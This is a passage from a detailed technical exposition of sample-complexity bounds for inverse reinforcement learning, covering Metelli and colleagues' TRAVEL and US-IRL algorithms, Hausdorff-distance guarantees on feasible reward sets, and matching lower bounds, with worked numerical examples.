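The upper bound follows from evaluating the policy π* under both rewards. Its return is Q*(s, a; r) under r and at most Q*(s, a; r̂) under r̂, and the two returns differ by D(π*). The same argument with π̂ gives the lower bound.

If no reward entry is off by more than u, no policy can accumulate an error of more than u/(1−γ′), so every Q-value is accurate to within that amount. This bound can be much too loose, because the lemma includes only the errors at the starting state-action pair and at the pairs an optimal policy visits.

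For example, suppose that in the target a driver chooses between the motorway and the back road every day, and today's choice has no effect on tomorrow. The true rewards are 1 for the motorway and 0.9 for the back road, the estimated reward is 0.995 for both, and γ′ = 0.9. The true Q-values are then 10 and 9.9, and the estimated ones are both 9.95. The back road's reward is wrong by 0.095, so the simple version bounds the error in the Q-values by 0.95. The actual error is 0.05, which is also the full lemma's bound. The motorway is optimal under both rewards, and its reward is wrong by only 0.005 a day, or 0.05 in total.

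### From Q-value error to a worse policy

The second lemma says how much an agent loses, under the true reward, by following a policy that is optimal for the estimated one:

loss ≤ (2/(1−γ′)) × the largest error in the optimal Q-values

The agent picks the action with the highest estimated Q-value. If the estimates are wrong by up to ε, it may overrate a poor action by ε and underrate the best one by ε, and so choose an action that is worse by up to 2ε. It can repeat this mistake at every step, lowering its total discounted reward by up to 2ε/(1−γ′).

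This can happen in the driver example. The estimated rewards make the two roads equally good, so an agent trained on them may take the back road every day. It then loses 0.1 a day, or 1 in total, even though no Q-value is wrong by more than 0.05. The total loss is exactly 2 × 0.05/(1 − 0.9), so the factor in the lemma cannot be smaller in general.

Applying one lemma after the other turns a reward error of u into a loss of up to 2u/(1−γ′)². A direct comparison gives a tighter bound. Replacing r with r̂ changes any policy's total by at most u/(1−γ′), and this applies to both π* and π̂, so the loss is at most 2u/(1−γ′). For the driver, the direct bound is 1.9, compared with 19 from the two lemmas. Metelli and colleagues' 2023 paper also converts reward error into policy loss with only one factor of the horizon.

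### Correctness for a pair of rewards

The guarantee of 2021 refers to two rewards, r from the true feasible set and ř from the estimated one. Usually r stands for the expert's own reward, which nobody knows, and ř for the reward that an IRL algorithm has picked. Metelli and colleagues call a sampling strategy correct for this pair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, two conditions hold:

- The estimated set contains a reward whose optimal Q-values in the target are all within ε of those of r.
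- The true set contains a reward whose optimal Q-values in the target are all within ε of those of ř.

Lindner and colleagues, who used similar conditions in 2022, compare them to recall and precision.

Neither condition compares ř with r. Suppose the IRL algorithm picks the zero reward. The true set also contains the zero reward, so precision holds with no error. Recall holds because of some other reward in the estimated set, but the learner cannot tell which one. The sampling strategy has met the definition, yet an agent trained on the zero reward can do anything in the target. The inclusion assumption doesn't help, because the zero reward is feasible in every environment.

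Metelli and colleagues also restate the guarantee in terms of policy loss, with 2ε/(1−γ′) in place of ε. The restated recall condition covers every policy that is optimal for the estimated reward, including the worst. This prevents a constant reward from counting as a good match for r, but the algorithm may still choose a constant reward as ř.

### Uniform sampling and its bound

The simplest strategy queries every state-action pair equally often. After each batch, the learner updates its confidence widths, divides the largest one by 1−γ′, and stops once the result is at most ε. The simple version of the first lemma then implies that the optimal Q-values in the target are accurate enough.

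The number of queries follows from the formula for the width. Once the learner has queried every state, the width after N queries of a pair is roughly γRmax/((1−γ)√N), without constants and logarithms, where Rmax is the largest possible reward. Dividing this by 1−γ′ and setting the result equal to ε gives N, and multiplying N by the number of pairs gives the bound that Metelli and colleagues proved:

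n ≤ Õ( γ² Rmax² SA / ((1−γ′)² (1−γ)² ε²) )

The factors have the following origins:

- SA is the number of state-action pairs, with no further factor of S because the guarantee concerns only one pair of rewards.
- Rmax²/(1−γ)² is the square of the largest value in the source. The learner needs the average next value for each pair, and this is harder to estimate when values can vary more.
- γ² appears because the next value enters the reward formula multiplied by γ. If γ were 0, the transition probabilities would have no effect on the inferred reward.
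- 1/(1−γ′)² comes from the target, where an agent can collect the same error in the reward at every step.
- 1/ε² is the usual price of accuracy when estimating averages.

The target's transition probabilities do not appear in the bound, because the proof allows for an agent that meets the largest error at every step. The precision half of the guarantee also relies on the unproved step mentioned earlier, which applies Hoeffding's inequality to a value function that depends on the samples.

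For a problem with S = 10, A = 4, ε = 0.1 and Rmax = 1, the formula is easy to evaluate. If γ = γ′ = 0.9, it gives

0.81 × 40 / (0.1² × 0.1² × 0.1²) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁷

or 810,000 queries for each pair. For ordinary reinforcement learning, the corresponding formula SA/((1−γ)³ε²) gives 4 × 10⁶. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, a survey, still give this as the optimal rate up to logarithms.

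| Source γ | Target γ′ | IRL, 2021 bound | Ordinary reinforcement learning in an environment with discount γ′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.2 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10⁶ |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 3.2 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10⁹ |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 3.9 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁹ |

Raising γ′ from 0.9 to 0.99 while the source stays the same makes the IRL bound a hundred times larger. The learner needs a more accurate reward because errors in it will count for longer. The IRL bound is then slightly below the bound for ordinary reinforcement learning, which is possible because the IRL learner already knows the target's dynamics. When both discount factors are 0.99, the IRL bound is about 98 times the ordinary one.

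These figures leave out constants and logarithms, and those can hide the difference in rates. With the full formula for the widths and δ = 0.05, uniform sampling needs about 2.9 billion queries when both discount factors are 0.9, while the explicit constants that Azar and colleagues gave in 2012 give about 2.5 billion for ordinary reinforcement learning. At 0.99, the numbers are about 51 trillion and 2.5 trillion, which shows uniform sampling's worse dependence on the horizon.

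The comparison also depends on whether ε refers to Q-values or to the policy. The stopping rule controls the error in the reward, so the direct argument applies and ε = 0.05 is enough to guarantee a policy loss of at most 0.1. This multiplies the leading term by 4, to 1.3 × 10⁸. To get the same guarantee through the second lemma, the learner would need ε = 0.005 when γ′ = 0.9, which would multiply the leading term by 400, to 1.3 × 10¹⁰.

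### Why the cube was out of reach

When γ′ = γ, the IRL bound contains 1/(1−γ) to the fourth power, while the bound for ordinary reinforcement learning contains the third. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a fourth power in ordinary reinforcement learning, and a tighter inequality lowers it to the third. Metelli and colleagues doubted that a tighter inequality alone would do the same for IRL. The third power depends on a special property of the variance, and they gave two reasons why they could not use that property.

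Azar and colleagues had shown that the variance of a policy's total reward satisfies its own Bellman equation:

variance at (s, a) = one-step variance at (s, a) + γ² × average variance at the next step

In this equation, the one-step variance takes the place of the reward. The equation bounds the sum of the one-step variances along a path, and the proof for ordinary reinforcement learning uses that bound to save a factor of 1/(1−γ).

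The equation requires the same transition probabilities throughout. In the transfer problem, the learner estimates average next values in the source, but the resulting errors accumulate along paths in the target. Suppose that an action in the source leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, and that the agent then stays there. The next value has a standard deviation of 5, but the agent takes this gamble only once on a path through the source. Suppose that in the target the same action leaves the agent where it is, so the agent can repeat it at every step. The learner's error about the gamble becomes an error in the reward for that action, which the agent collects each time. With γ′ = 0.9, the discounted standard deviations add up to 50.

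The other reason is that the learner doesn't know the relevant value function. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it knows the reward and can estimate the optimal value function and its variance from its model. In IRL, V depends on the unknown reward r, so the learner can't easily calculate a width from the variance of V. Hoeffding's inequality instead uses the range of V, which is known in advance.

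These reasons explain why the proof gets no better than the fourth power, but they do not show that any algorithm needs that many samples. In the example, the estimated set may contain a reward that matches r better in the target environment than the reward used in the proof does. Metelli and colleagues left open whether their bound is tight and whether IRL is intrinsically harder than reinforcement learning.

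In 2022, Lindner and colleagues extended the analysis of uniform sampling to a finite horizon and obtained a bound of H⁵Rmax²SA/ε². They explain that one factor of H arises because the reward can depend on the step. With a reward that does not depend on the step, the bound has H⁴, which corresponds to the fourth power of 1/(1−γ). Their guarantee is stronger in one respect, because they do not assume that the learner knows the environment where it will use the reward.

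### TRAVEL and its gap-dependent bound

Uniform sampling queries every action equally often, even those that no sensible policy would take in the target environment. Metelli and colleagues therefore proposed an adaptive algorithm, TRAVEL (Transferable Reward Active IRL). It follows *Almost Horizon-Free Structure-Aware Best Policy Identification with a Generative Model* (Zanette, Kochenderfer and Brunskill, 2019), which used the gaps between the Q-values of different actions to save samples in ordinary reinforcement learning.

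TRAVEL samples in batches. Before each batch, an IRL algorithm chosen by the user picks a reward from the current estimated set. TRAVEL then considers all policies whose value in the target, under this reward, is within 4ε′ of the best, where ε′ is the accuracy reached so far. With high probability, these include optimal policies for all the rewards that matter to the guarantee. TRAVEL can predict the widths that would result from any division of the next batch among the state-action pairs, and from them compute the largest discounted total of widths under any of these policies. It chooses the division that minimizes this total. The minimized total becomes the new ε′, and TRAVEL stops when ε′ is at most ε.

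The first simulation lemma includes only the reward errors at state-action pairs that optimal policies visit, so TRAVEL queries the pairs that a nearly optimal policy might visit.

The bound depends on the gap Δ(s, a), which is how much worse action a is than the best action in state s of the target. TRAVEL measures it under the true feasible reward that is closest to the one the IRL algorithm picked. If ε′ is the accuracy before the last batch and ε the accuracy after it, the number of queries for each pair is at most of the order of the smaller of

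γ² Rmax² / ((1−γ′)² (1−γ)² ε²) and γ² Rmax² ε′² / ((1−γ)² Δ(s, a)² ε²)

The left-hand expression is the bound for uniform sampling. The right-hand one is smaller when Δ(s, a) exceeds (1−γ′)ε′. In the example with γ = γ′ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, if ε′ = 0.2 and an action is worse than the best by 0.5, the bound for that action is about 1,300 queries instead of 810,000.

The total number of queries falls by much less, at most by a factor of A. Every state has at least one optimal action, with a gap of zero, and the bound for that action is the same as under uniform sampling. In the example, at least 8.1 million of the 32 million queries remain, however bad the other actions are.

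The gaps also depend on the IRL algorithm. If it picks the zero reward, every gap is zero and the bound gives no saving. A reward with large gaps allows a larger saving. Batch size also affects the bound. With a very large first batch, ε′ is still at its starting value of 1/(1−γ′), and only gaps above 1 help. Small batches keep ε′ close to ε, but require TRAVEL to solve its allocation problem more often. Since ε′ depends on how the run unfolds, nobody can calculate the gap-dependent bound beforehand.

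### The experiments of 2021

In three experiments, Metelli and colleagues scored a learned policy by comparing its value under the true reward with the best possible value in each state of the target environment, then summing the squared differences.

The first experiment tested transfer in a 3×3 gridworld with an obstacle in the central cell that turns the agent back with probability p. The best route goes through the obstacle at p = 0 and around it at p = 1. The expert acted in a source environment with p = 0.8, and the target environments had p = 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Metelli and colleagues compared TRAVEL with behavioural cloning, which estimates the expert's policy and copies it in the target. TRAVEL used Max Gap-IRL, which picks the reward that maximises the smallest gap between the expert's action and its alternatives. Over 200 runs, cloning did well in the target with p = 0.8 and got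 worse as the target became less like the source. TRAVEL's rewards led to an optimal policy in all four targets.

The second experiment compared TRAVEL with uniform sampling on a chain of 6 states with 10 actions. Over 300 runs, TRAVEL came close to the best possible performance with less than half the samples that uniform sampling needed. Uniform sampling seemed to do better when both had few samples. With ten actions, the gap-dependent bound allows up to a tenfold saving, so the result is compatible with the theory but doesn't test its exact form.

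In the third, Metelli and colleagues paired TRAVEL with four IRL algorithms on 200 random MDPs. Max Gap-IRL, a maximum-entropy algorithm and a linear one all converged faster than an algorithm that picked a random reward from the estimated set. The random choice improved as the set became more accurate, but its error did not easily get close to zero. The rule for choosing a reward made a clear difference even when the set was well estimated, and the sample bound does not cover this choice.

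Lindner and colleagues repeated the comparison between TRAVEL and uniform sampling on the same three families of environments. They modified TRAVEL to use the estimated source as its target, and counted the samples needed to bring the loss below 0.4 of the difference between the best and worst policies. The averages over 50 runs were:

| Environment | TRAVEL | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 76 | 78 |
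| Gridworld | 35 | 43 |
| Random MDPs | 27 | 22 |

TRAVEL's advantage on the chain almost disappeared, and TRAVEL did worse on the random MDPs. However, a threshold of 0.4 is loose, and TRAVEL also showed no advantage at small sample sizes in the original experiment.

Lindner and colleagues also varied the batch size in their own environment, where four paths lead to different goals. With the smallest batches, TRAVEL needed 1,560 samples on average, compared with 1,900 for uniform sampling. With batches two and four times as large, TRAVEL used exactly 2,000 and 4,000 samples in every run, probably because it met the threshold after a single batch, before it could adapt.

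All the 2021 experiments used rewards that depend only on the state, although the theorems also cover rewards that depend on the action. This matters in the gridworld. A reward of 1 for each of the expert's actions and 0 for every other action is feasible in the source, and it separates the expert's action from the alternatives by 1 in every state. An agent trained on it would repeat the expert's old choices in every target and do no better than behavioural cloning. A state-only reward can favour the expert's actions only through the states they lead to, so it can remain useful when an obstacle is added. The success in the gridworld may therefore owe much to this restriction, and the experiments don't test whether Max Gap-IRL would find a transferable reward without it.

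The theory does not support the restriction to state-only rewards either, because the reward constructed in the error-propagation theorem generally depends on the action, even when the true reward does not. In their 2023 paper, Metelli and colleagues give an example with two final states, in which the expert's action is slightly more likely than the alternative to reach the first. The true reward is 1 in the first state and −1 in the second. If a small estimation error makes the expert's action appear slightly less likely than the alternative to reach the first state, every state-only reward in the estimated set must give the second state at least as much reward as the first. The closest such reward gives 0 to both, so it is wrong by 1 however small the estimation error was.

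## Measuring error over the whole set, and the upper bound of 2023

The 2021 guarantee covers only one reward from the true feasible set and one from the estimated set, so it is of no use to someone who later prefers a different reward from the estimated set. In 2023, Metelli and colleagues required every reward in each set to have a close counterpart in the other. They proved an upper bound on the number of samples this takes in finite-horizon problems, when the learner has a generative model of both the environment and the expert.

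### The distance between two sets of rewards

The new criterion measures the distance between two rewards by their largest difference at any state, action and step:

d(r, r̂) = max |r_h(s, a) − r̂_h(s, a)|

All rewards must lie between −1 and 1. Without this limit, the distance between two different feasible sets would usually be infinite, because doubling a reward keeps it feasible and doubles its distance from the other set.

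The Hausdorff distance extends d to sets. For each reward in the true set R, we find the closest reward in the estimated set R̂ and note how far away it is. We then do the same for each reward in R̂, looking for the closest one in R. The Hausdorff distance, dist(R, R̂), is the largest of all these numbers:

dist(R, R̂) = max { sup over r in R of inf over r̂ in R̂ of d(r, r̂), sup over r̂ in R̂ of inf over r in R of d(r, r̂) }

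Here "inf" selects the closest counterpart and "sup" the reward whose closest counterpart is furthest away.

In the delivery example, x and y are the rewards for the motorway and the back road, and g and b are the rewards for a punctual and a late handover. The true set consists of the rewards with x − y + 0.3(g − b) ≥ 0. After 20 queries for each road, the learner estimated the coefficient 0.3 as 0.15. The true reward that is hardest to match is x = −0.3, y = 0.3, g = 1, b = −1 (or another with the same x − y), and the closest reward in the estimated set is 0.15 away. In the other direction, one of the worst cases in the estimated set is x = 1, y = 0.7, g = −1, b = 1, which describes a driver who likes the motorway and prefers to be late. The closest reward in the true set is 0.1875 away. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of these two distances, 0.1875.

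An algorithm meets the new requirement if dist(R, R̂) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The 2021 criterion compares Q-values instead of rewards, and it has no sup because it fixes the two rewards in advance. If both fixed rewards are zero, the error is zero however bad the estimates are. The Hausdorff distance avoids this problem, because when it is at most ε, every reward an IRL algorithm could pick from the estimated set is within ε of a truly feasible one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) uses the same distance for discounted problems.

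### Similar problems have similar feasible sets

Sampling can only work if a small error in the estimated transition probabilities leads to a small error in the feasible set. Metelli and colleagues proved that it does. Their theorem bounds the Hausdorff distance by

dist(R, R̂) ≤ 2ρ/(1 + ρ) ≤ 2ρ

where ρ is the largest value, over all states, actions and steps, of

(H − h + 1) × (1[the two policies disagree on whether the expert ever takes a] + Σ |p_h(s′ | s, a) − p̂_h(s′ | s, a)|)

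The factor H − h + 1 is the number of steps left. The sum over next states is the L1 distance between the true and estimated probabilities.

The proof starts with any reward r in the true set, written in the explicit form with its values V and penalties ζ. As in 2021, we keep V and ζ but replace the true probabilities and policy with the estimated ones. This gives a reward r̃ that is feasible for the estimated problem. Let u be the largest difference between r and r̃.

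However, r̃ may fall outside the permitted range. Metelli and colleagues give an example with two states and ten steps. The expert always stays in its current state, earning a reward of 0 per step in the first state and 1 per step in the second. Suppose the estimated probabilities are reversed, so that the expert's action always appears to lead to the other state. At the first step, the construction then gives the expert's action a reward of −9 in the first state and 10 in the second.

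Dividing r̃ by 1 + u solves the problem. Since r never exceeds 1 in size, r̃ never exceeds 1 + u, and the result lies between −1 and 1. In the example u = 9, so the two rewards become −0.9 and 1. Dividing all rewards by the same positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The distance from the original reward is now

|r − r̃/(1 + u)| = |r − r̃ + u r| / (1 + u) ≤ 2u/(1 + u)

so the rescaling at most doubles the error.

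It remains to show that u is at most ρ. The values at the next step are at most H − h in size, so an L1 error of η in the probabilities changes the average next value by at most (H − h)η. For the policy part, the paper assumes that no penalty exceeds H − h + 1, but a penalty can be twice that. At the last step, for example, the expert's action can have a reward of 1 and the alternative −1, which makes the penalty 2. The policy part of ρ should therefore be doubled. This does not affect the sample bound below, because there the learner knows which actions the expert takes. Swapping the two problems proves the other half of the theorem.

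The theorem's bound can be quite loose. In the delivery example, the L1 error for the motorway is 0.2 with two steps left, so ρ = 0.4 and the bound is 0.57, about three times the actual distance of 0.1875.

### Three restrictions that break continuity

The theorem depends on being free to adjust the reward of each action at each step. Metelli and colleagues give three examples in which a common restriction removes some of this freedom, and the feasible sets stay far apart no matter how close the transition probabilities are.

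The first restriction makes rewards depend only on the state, as in the earlier example with two final states. To put numbers on it, call these states "plus" and "minus", and suppose that at the first of two steps the expert's action leads to plus with probability 0.51 and the alternative with probability 0.50. With rewards g for plus and b for minus, the expert's action is optimal if

0.01 × (g − b) ≥ 0

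or g ≥ b. If the learner estimates 0.49 instead of 0.51, the condition reverses to g ≤ b, and a true reward of g = 1 and b = −1 is at a distance of 1 from the estimated set. The distance is the same if the two probabilities are 0.5001 and 0.4999. If rewards may depend on the action, a tiny change is enough: adding 0.01 to the first-step reward for the expert's action and subtracting 0.01 from that for the alternative makes the expert optimal again.

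More samples would correct the sign in this problem. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,000 queries put the estimate within 0.01 of the truth with 95 per cent confidence. If the true probability were 0.5001, the learner would need about 180 million. The number grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.5, so no fixed number is enough for all problems. If both actions have a probability of exactly 0.5, every state-only reward is feasible, but almost any estimate excludes half of them. Komanduru and Honorio avoided this difficulty in 2019 by assuming a minimum gap β and looking for only one valid reward.

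In the second example, the reward may depend on the action but not on the step. There are two steps, and the expert visits the same state at both, taking action A at the first and B at the second. The second choice shows that B has at least as high a reward as A, so the expert must have chosen A at the first step because of where it leads. Suppose A is slightly more likely than B to keep the expert in this state, where B will earn 1, and less likely to move it to another, where every action earns 0.5. If the learner estimates that A is slightly less likely than B to keep the expert there, any reward that explains the expert's choices must make the other state at least as good. The closest such reward gives 0.75 to both, so the distance is at least 0.25.

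The third restriction requires every action the expert avoids to be worse by at least a fixed margin. Take the plus and minus states again, but with 11 steps, and let the agent remain in whichever state it reaches. If the expert's action leads to plus with probability 0.51 and the alternative with 0.50, the largest possible margin at the first step is 2.2. Immediate rewards of 1 and −1 contribute 2, and the ten later steps contribute 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. If the learner estimates 0.50 for both actions, the largest possible margin is 2, and no reward at all satisfies a required margin of 2.2. (The paper states this example with an estimate on the other side of 0.50, where a reward favouring minus reaches the same margin, but its proof uses 0.50.)

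Metelli and colleagues add that the examples show only that a learner cannot reliably recover the restricted set by treating estimated probabilities as true ones, not that state-only rewards are unlearnable in general. This limitation is a problem for anyone who wants to reuse a reward, because the larger set that the 2023 guarantee requires includes rewards for simply copying the expert.

### Why the learner needs all the transition probabilities

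The Hausdorff distance covers all feasible rewards, so the learner has to allow for the value function V whose average is most distorted by sampling errors. If V lies between −M and M, the largest possible error in this average is M times the L1 distance between the true and estimated transition probabilities. The learner must therefore estimate the whole vector of transition probabilities accurately.

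Suppose an action leads to each of ten states with probability 0.1, and the learner samples it 10,000 times. If V is fixed before sampling and equals 1 in five of the states and −1 in the others, the typical error in the estimated average of V is 0.008. The typical L1 distance between the estimated and true transition probabilities is 0.024, three times as large. This ratio grows as √S, where S is the number of states, so making the L1 distance as small as the error in the average takes about S times as many samples.

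The extra cost depends on the confidence required. The L1 distance equals the largest error over the 2^S functions V whose values are all 1 or −1. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error for each of them, and the learner can divide the permitted risk δ equally among all 2^S. This replaces log(1/δ) with

log(2^S/δ) = log(1/δ) + S log 2

so S adds to log(1/δ) instead of multiplying it. If the learner wants very high confidence, log(1/δ) dominates and the cost of covering every reward is small. At ordinary confidence levels with many states, S dominates and the total number of samples grows as S².

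Metelli and colleagues warn that a naive use of a standard L1 inequality gives the product S log(1/δ). *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) states the inequality in this weaker form. For a distribution over ten states and a risk of 1 in 48,000, the product is 108, while the sum above is 17.7. The 2023 proof instead obtains a sum through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another.

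### US-IRL and its upper bound

The algorithm, US-IRL (UniformSampling-IRL), queries every state, action and step once per round. For the main result, Metelli and colleagues assume that the learner already knows the expert's policy, so only the transitions are uncertain. After n rounds, the proof uses the width

C_h(s, a) = 2√2 × (H − h + 1) × √(β(n, δ)/n)

with β(n, δ) = log(SAH/δ) + (S − 1) log(e(1 + n/(S − 1))). The symbol β no longer stands for a gap between actions. The algorithm stops when every width is at most ε.

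This formula follows from three inequalities. The continuity theorem bounds the Hausdorff distance by 2(H − h + 1) times the L1 distance at the worst state, action and step. Pinsker's inequality bounds the L1 distance by the square root of twice the KL divergence. With probability at least 1 − δ, the KL divergence is at most β(n, δ)/n for all states, actions and steps, and for every n.

The width is largest at the first step, where H steps remain. The algorithm therefore stops once

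n ≥ 8H² β(n, δ)/ε²

Since n also appears inside β, the stopping time has no simple formula. A lemma in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) gives an explicit upper bound for inequalities of this type. Multiplying by the SAH queries in each round gives the theorem:

total samples ≤ (8H³SA/ε²) × (log(SAH/δ) + (S − 1)C)

where C grows only logarithmically. The bound is therefore of order H³SA/ε² × (log(1/δ) + S), apart from logarithmic factors, and the lower bound in the same paper has the same order.

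Two of the three factors of H arise because values can be as large as H and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the error. The third arises because the learner estimates a separate distribution for each step. If the transition probabilities do not depend on the step, the learner can pool the samples from all H steps, and the bound falls to order H²SA/ε² × (log(1/δ) + S). The rewards must still be allowed to depend on the step, because the second counterexample shows that the guarantee fails otherwise.

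Errors at later steps matter less because fewer steps remain, so US-IRL wastes some queries by sampling all steps equally. With H = 12, choosing the number of queries for each step according to its width would reduce the total to about 38 per cent of the uniform total. For long horizons the saving approaches two thirds, which changes the constant in the bound but not its order.

### The stopping rule in numbers

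Take S = 10, A = 4, H = 12, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. There are 480 combinations of state, action and step, and 8H²/ε² is 115,200, so the algorithm stops at the smallest n with

n ≥ 115,200 × (10.78 + 9 × log(e(1 + n/9)))

The solution is about 17.3 million queries for each combination, or 8.3 billion in total.

The paper's main text gives the width with 2β instead of β under the square root. This multiplies the width by √2 and would double the theorem's leading constant from 8 to 16. The proof derives the width with β, so 8 is correct. The printed width would still give a valid guarantee, but it would require about twice as many samples.

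The logarithmic factor C also changed between the April 2023 preprint and the July conference version. The preprint's formula gives fewer samples than its proof requires, and the conference version corrected the formula.

| Calculation | Total samples |
|---|---|
| Stopping rule in the proof | 8.3 billion |
| Stopping rule as printed in the main text | 17 billion |
| Theorem, conference version | 15 billion |
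| Theorem, preprint | 7.3 billion |
| Stopping rule when transitions do not depend on the step | 0.68 billion |

The true requirement may be much lower. The widths depend only on the number of queries, not on their results, so the learner can calculate the stopping time before the first query. It therefore doesn't need an inequality that holds for every n at once. If it fixes n in advance and uses the argument with 2^S functions, the condition becomes

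n ≥ (8H²/ε²) × (log(SAH/δ) + S log 2)

This has the same leading constant, but log 2 replaces the large factor C. The total falls to 0.98 billion samples, about an eighth of what US-IRL uses for the same guarantee.

### From reward error to policy loss

All these figures refer to an error of 0.1 in the reward. Metelli and colleagues convert a guarantee on rewards into two others:

- If the rewards are accurate to within ε, the optimal Q-values are accurate to within Hε.
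- A policy that is optimal for the estimated reward loses at most 2Hε under the true one.

The reasons are the same as in the discounted case, with H in place of 1/(1−γ). Bounding the policy loss through Q-values would again give a looser bound, 2H²ε.

With H = 12 and ε = 0.1, the Q-values are accurate to within 1.2 and the policy loss is at most 2.4. Total rewards range from −12 to 12, so the 8.3 billion samples guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of the range. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the learner needs ε = 0.1/24, and the stopping rule then requires 6.7 trillion samples.

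In general, the conversion multiplies the bound by a factor of order H², giving H⁵SA/ε² × (log(1/δ) + S). Lindner and colleagues' bound for a fixed pair of rewards also has H⁵, but without the added S. For ordinary reinforcement learning with transitions that depend on the step, the comparable figure is H⁴SA/ε². This compares only upper bounds. Metelli and colleagues left lower bounds for Q-values and policies to later work, so going through reward error may require more samples than necessary.

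The conversions also give a guarantee for any single reward ř picked from the estimated set. Some truly feasible reward lies within ε of ř, and the expert is optimal under that reward. Under ř, the expert's policy is therefore at most 2Hε worse than the best policy in the source environment. This holds for every selection rule, even one chosen after sampling.

The paper states the conversions for the source environment, but the distance d does not involve transition probabilities, so the same argument works in any environment with the same states, actions and horizon. In each, the estimated set contains a reward whose optimal policies lose at most 2Hε under the expert's true reward. But the learner can't tell which reward that is, and ř may be a different one. Metelli and colleagues list the link between their guarantee and a reward picked by a specific criterion as an open question.

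### When the expert's policy is unknown and random

Uniform sampling reveals a deterministic expert's policy without extra samples, but with a random expert the learner has to observe every action the expert ever takes.

Missing one of the expert's actions can cause a large error even if the expert rarely takes it. Suppose the expert takes action A 99 per cent of the time and B the rest. An optimal expert takes both only if they are equally good. A learner that has seen only A would allow a reward of 1 for A and −1 for B. If both actions have the same effect on the next state, every truly feasible reward must give them the same value at that step, so the closest one gives 0 to both and the distance is 1. The distance would be the same however rarely the expert took B.

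Metelli and colleagues therefore assume that the expert takes each of its actions with at least some known probability π_min. The chance of missing such an action in n observations is at most (1 − π_min)^n, so the learner can limit this risk to δ with

n ≥ log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min))

observations in one state at one step. Covering all states, steps and actions adds a term of order SH log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − π_min)) to the bound, again without logarithmic factors. They also prove a lower bound of this order for a learner that knows the transitions but not the policy. It goes to infinity as π_min goes to zero, so without the assumption no finite number of samples is enough for every expert.

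The extra term has no factor of 1/ε², and it rarely matters in practice. In the example above with π_min = 0.01, the algorithm needs about 2,800 observations of the expert for each state and step. US-IRL already makes 69 million queries there to learn the transitions, and each query also returns an action from the expert. The policy would be harder to learn than the transitions only if π_min were below about one in a million.

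## The lower bound of 2023 and where each factor comes from

US-IRL needs 8.3 billion queries in the worked example, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the problem is hard or the algorithm is wasteful. In the same 2023 paper, Metelli and colleagues therefore proved a lower bound. It applies to every learner with a generative model, including those that choose queries adaptively, and it holds even if the learner knows the expert's policy from the start. The earlier lower bound by Komanduru and Honorio, of order S log S, did not depend on the number of actions, the horizon or an accuracy chosen by the user.

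### The theorem and its two regimes

The theorem assumes S ≥ 9, A ≥ 2, H ≥ 12 and δ ≤ 1/32. Take any algorithm that estimates the feasible set to within a Hausdorff distance of ε with probability at least 1 − δ. There is then a problem on which it needs, on average, at least

(1/1024) × (H³SA/ε²) × (½ log(1/δ) + S/5)

samples. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H³ becomes H² and 1/1024 becomes 1/512. Apart from constants and logarithms, these rates are the same as those of US-IRL, so no algorithm can have a better rate in the worst case. Adaptive sampling may still help on easier problems. Metelli and colleagues leave open how to measure the difficulty of a particular problem when there is no reward from which to compute gaps between actions.

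In the last bracket, the confidence term, ½ log(1/δ), is larger than S/5 only if δ is below e^(−2S/5), which is 0.018 for 10 states and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ for 100 states. With many states, the term in S therefore dominates at any ordinary confidence level, as in the upper bound.

The proof treats each term separately, using the same strategy. It lists problems that produce nearly the same data but have feasible sets at least 2ε apart. An estimate cannot be closer than ε to two such sets at once, so an algorithm that meets the guarantee must tell the problems apart. The number of queries needed to do so is a lower bound.

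### One hidden action and the confidence term

The problems behind the confidence term follow a template that *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) used for learning a good policy in ordinary reinforcement learning. Each episode starts in a waiting state. At each step before H̄, the process stays there or moves on with equal probability, and at step H̄ it must move on if it is still waiting. It then passes through a root state and moves at random to one of S − 4 branch states. Every action in a branch state leads to one of two final states, "plus" and "minus", with probability 1/2 each, and the process stays in that final state until the episode ends. The expert always takes the same action, a₀.

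Each of the other problems differs from this base problem at one combination of branch state, action and step. In that state and at that step, a hidden action a* other than a₀ leads to plus with probability 1/2 + ε′ and to minus with probability 1/2 − ε′. A branch state can occur at any step from 3 to H̄ + 2, so there are (S − 4)(A − 1)H̄ possible combinations, which is of order SAH with H̄ = H/2. If the transitions can't depend on the step, the same change has to apply at every step, and the number of combinations is only of order SA. This is why the other version of the theorem lacks the factor of H.

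The waiting state lets an episode reach each branch state at many different steps, so the proof can extend to learners that can only sample episodes. It doesn't make the task harder for a learner with a generative model, which can query any branch state directly.

To see why the learner has to find a*, suppose that plus gives a reward of −1 at every remaining step and minus a reward of 1. The hidden action is then worse than a₀ in the long run, by 2ε′(H − h*), where h* is the step at which it occurs. A reward function can therefore give a* an immediate reward of 1 and a₀ only 1 − 2ε′(H − h*), and a₀ will still be optimal. In the base problem, both actions have the same consequences, so a feasible reward must give a₀ at least as much immediately as a*. The closest one gives both 1 − ε′(H − h*). The distance between the two feasible sets is thus at least

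ε′(H − h*)

In the worked example, H = 12 and ε = 0.1, so H̄ = 6 and the latest possible h* is 8. With ε′ = 0.05, the hidden action leads to plus with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5. Four steps remain after h*, so this lowers the action's future reward by 0.4. A feasible reward can therefore give 1 to a* and 0.6 to a₀, while the closest reward in the base problem gives 0.8 to both. The distance between the two rewards is 0.2, or 2ε.

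In general, the proof sets ε′ = 2ε/(H − H̄ − 2), which is of order ε/H. A longer horizon makes the problem harder because a smaller difference in probability is then enough to move the feasible set by 2ε.

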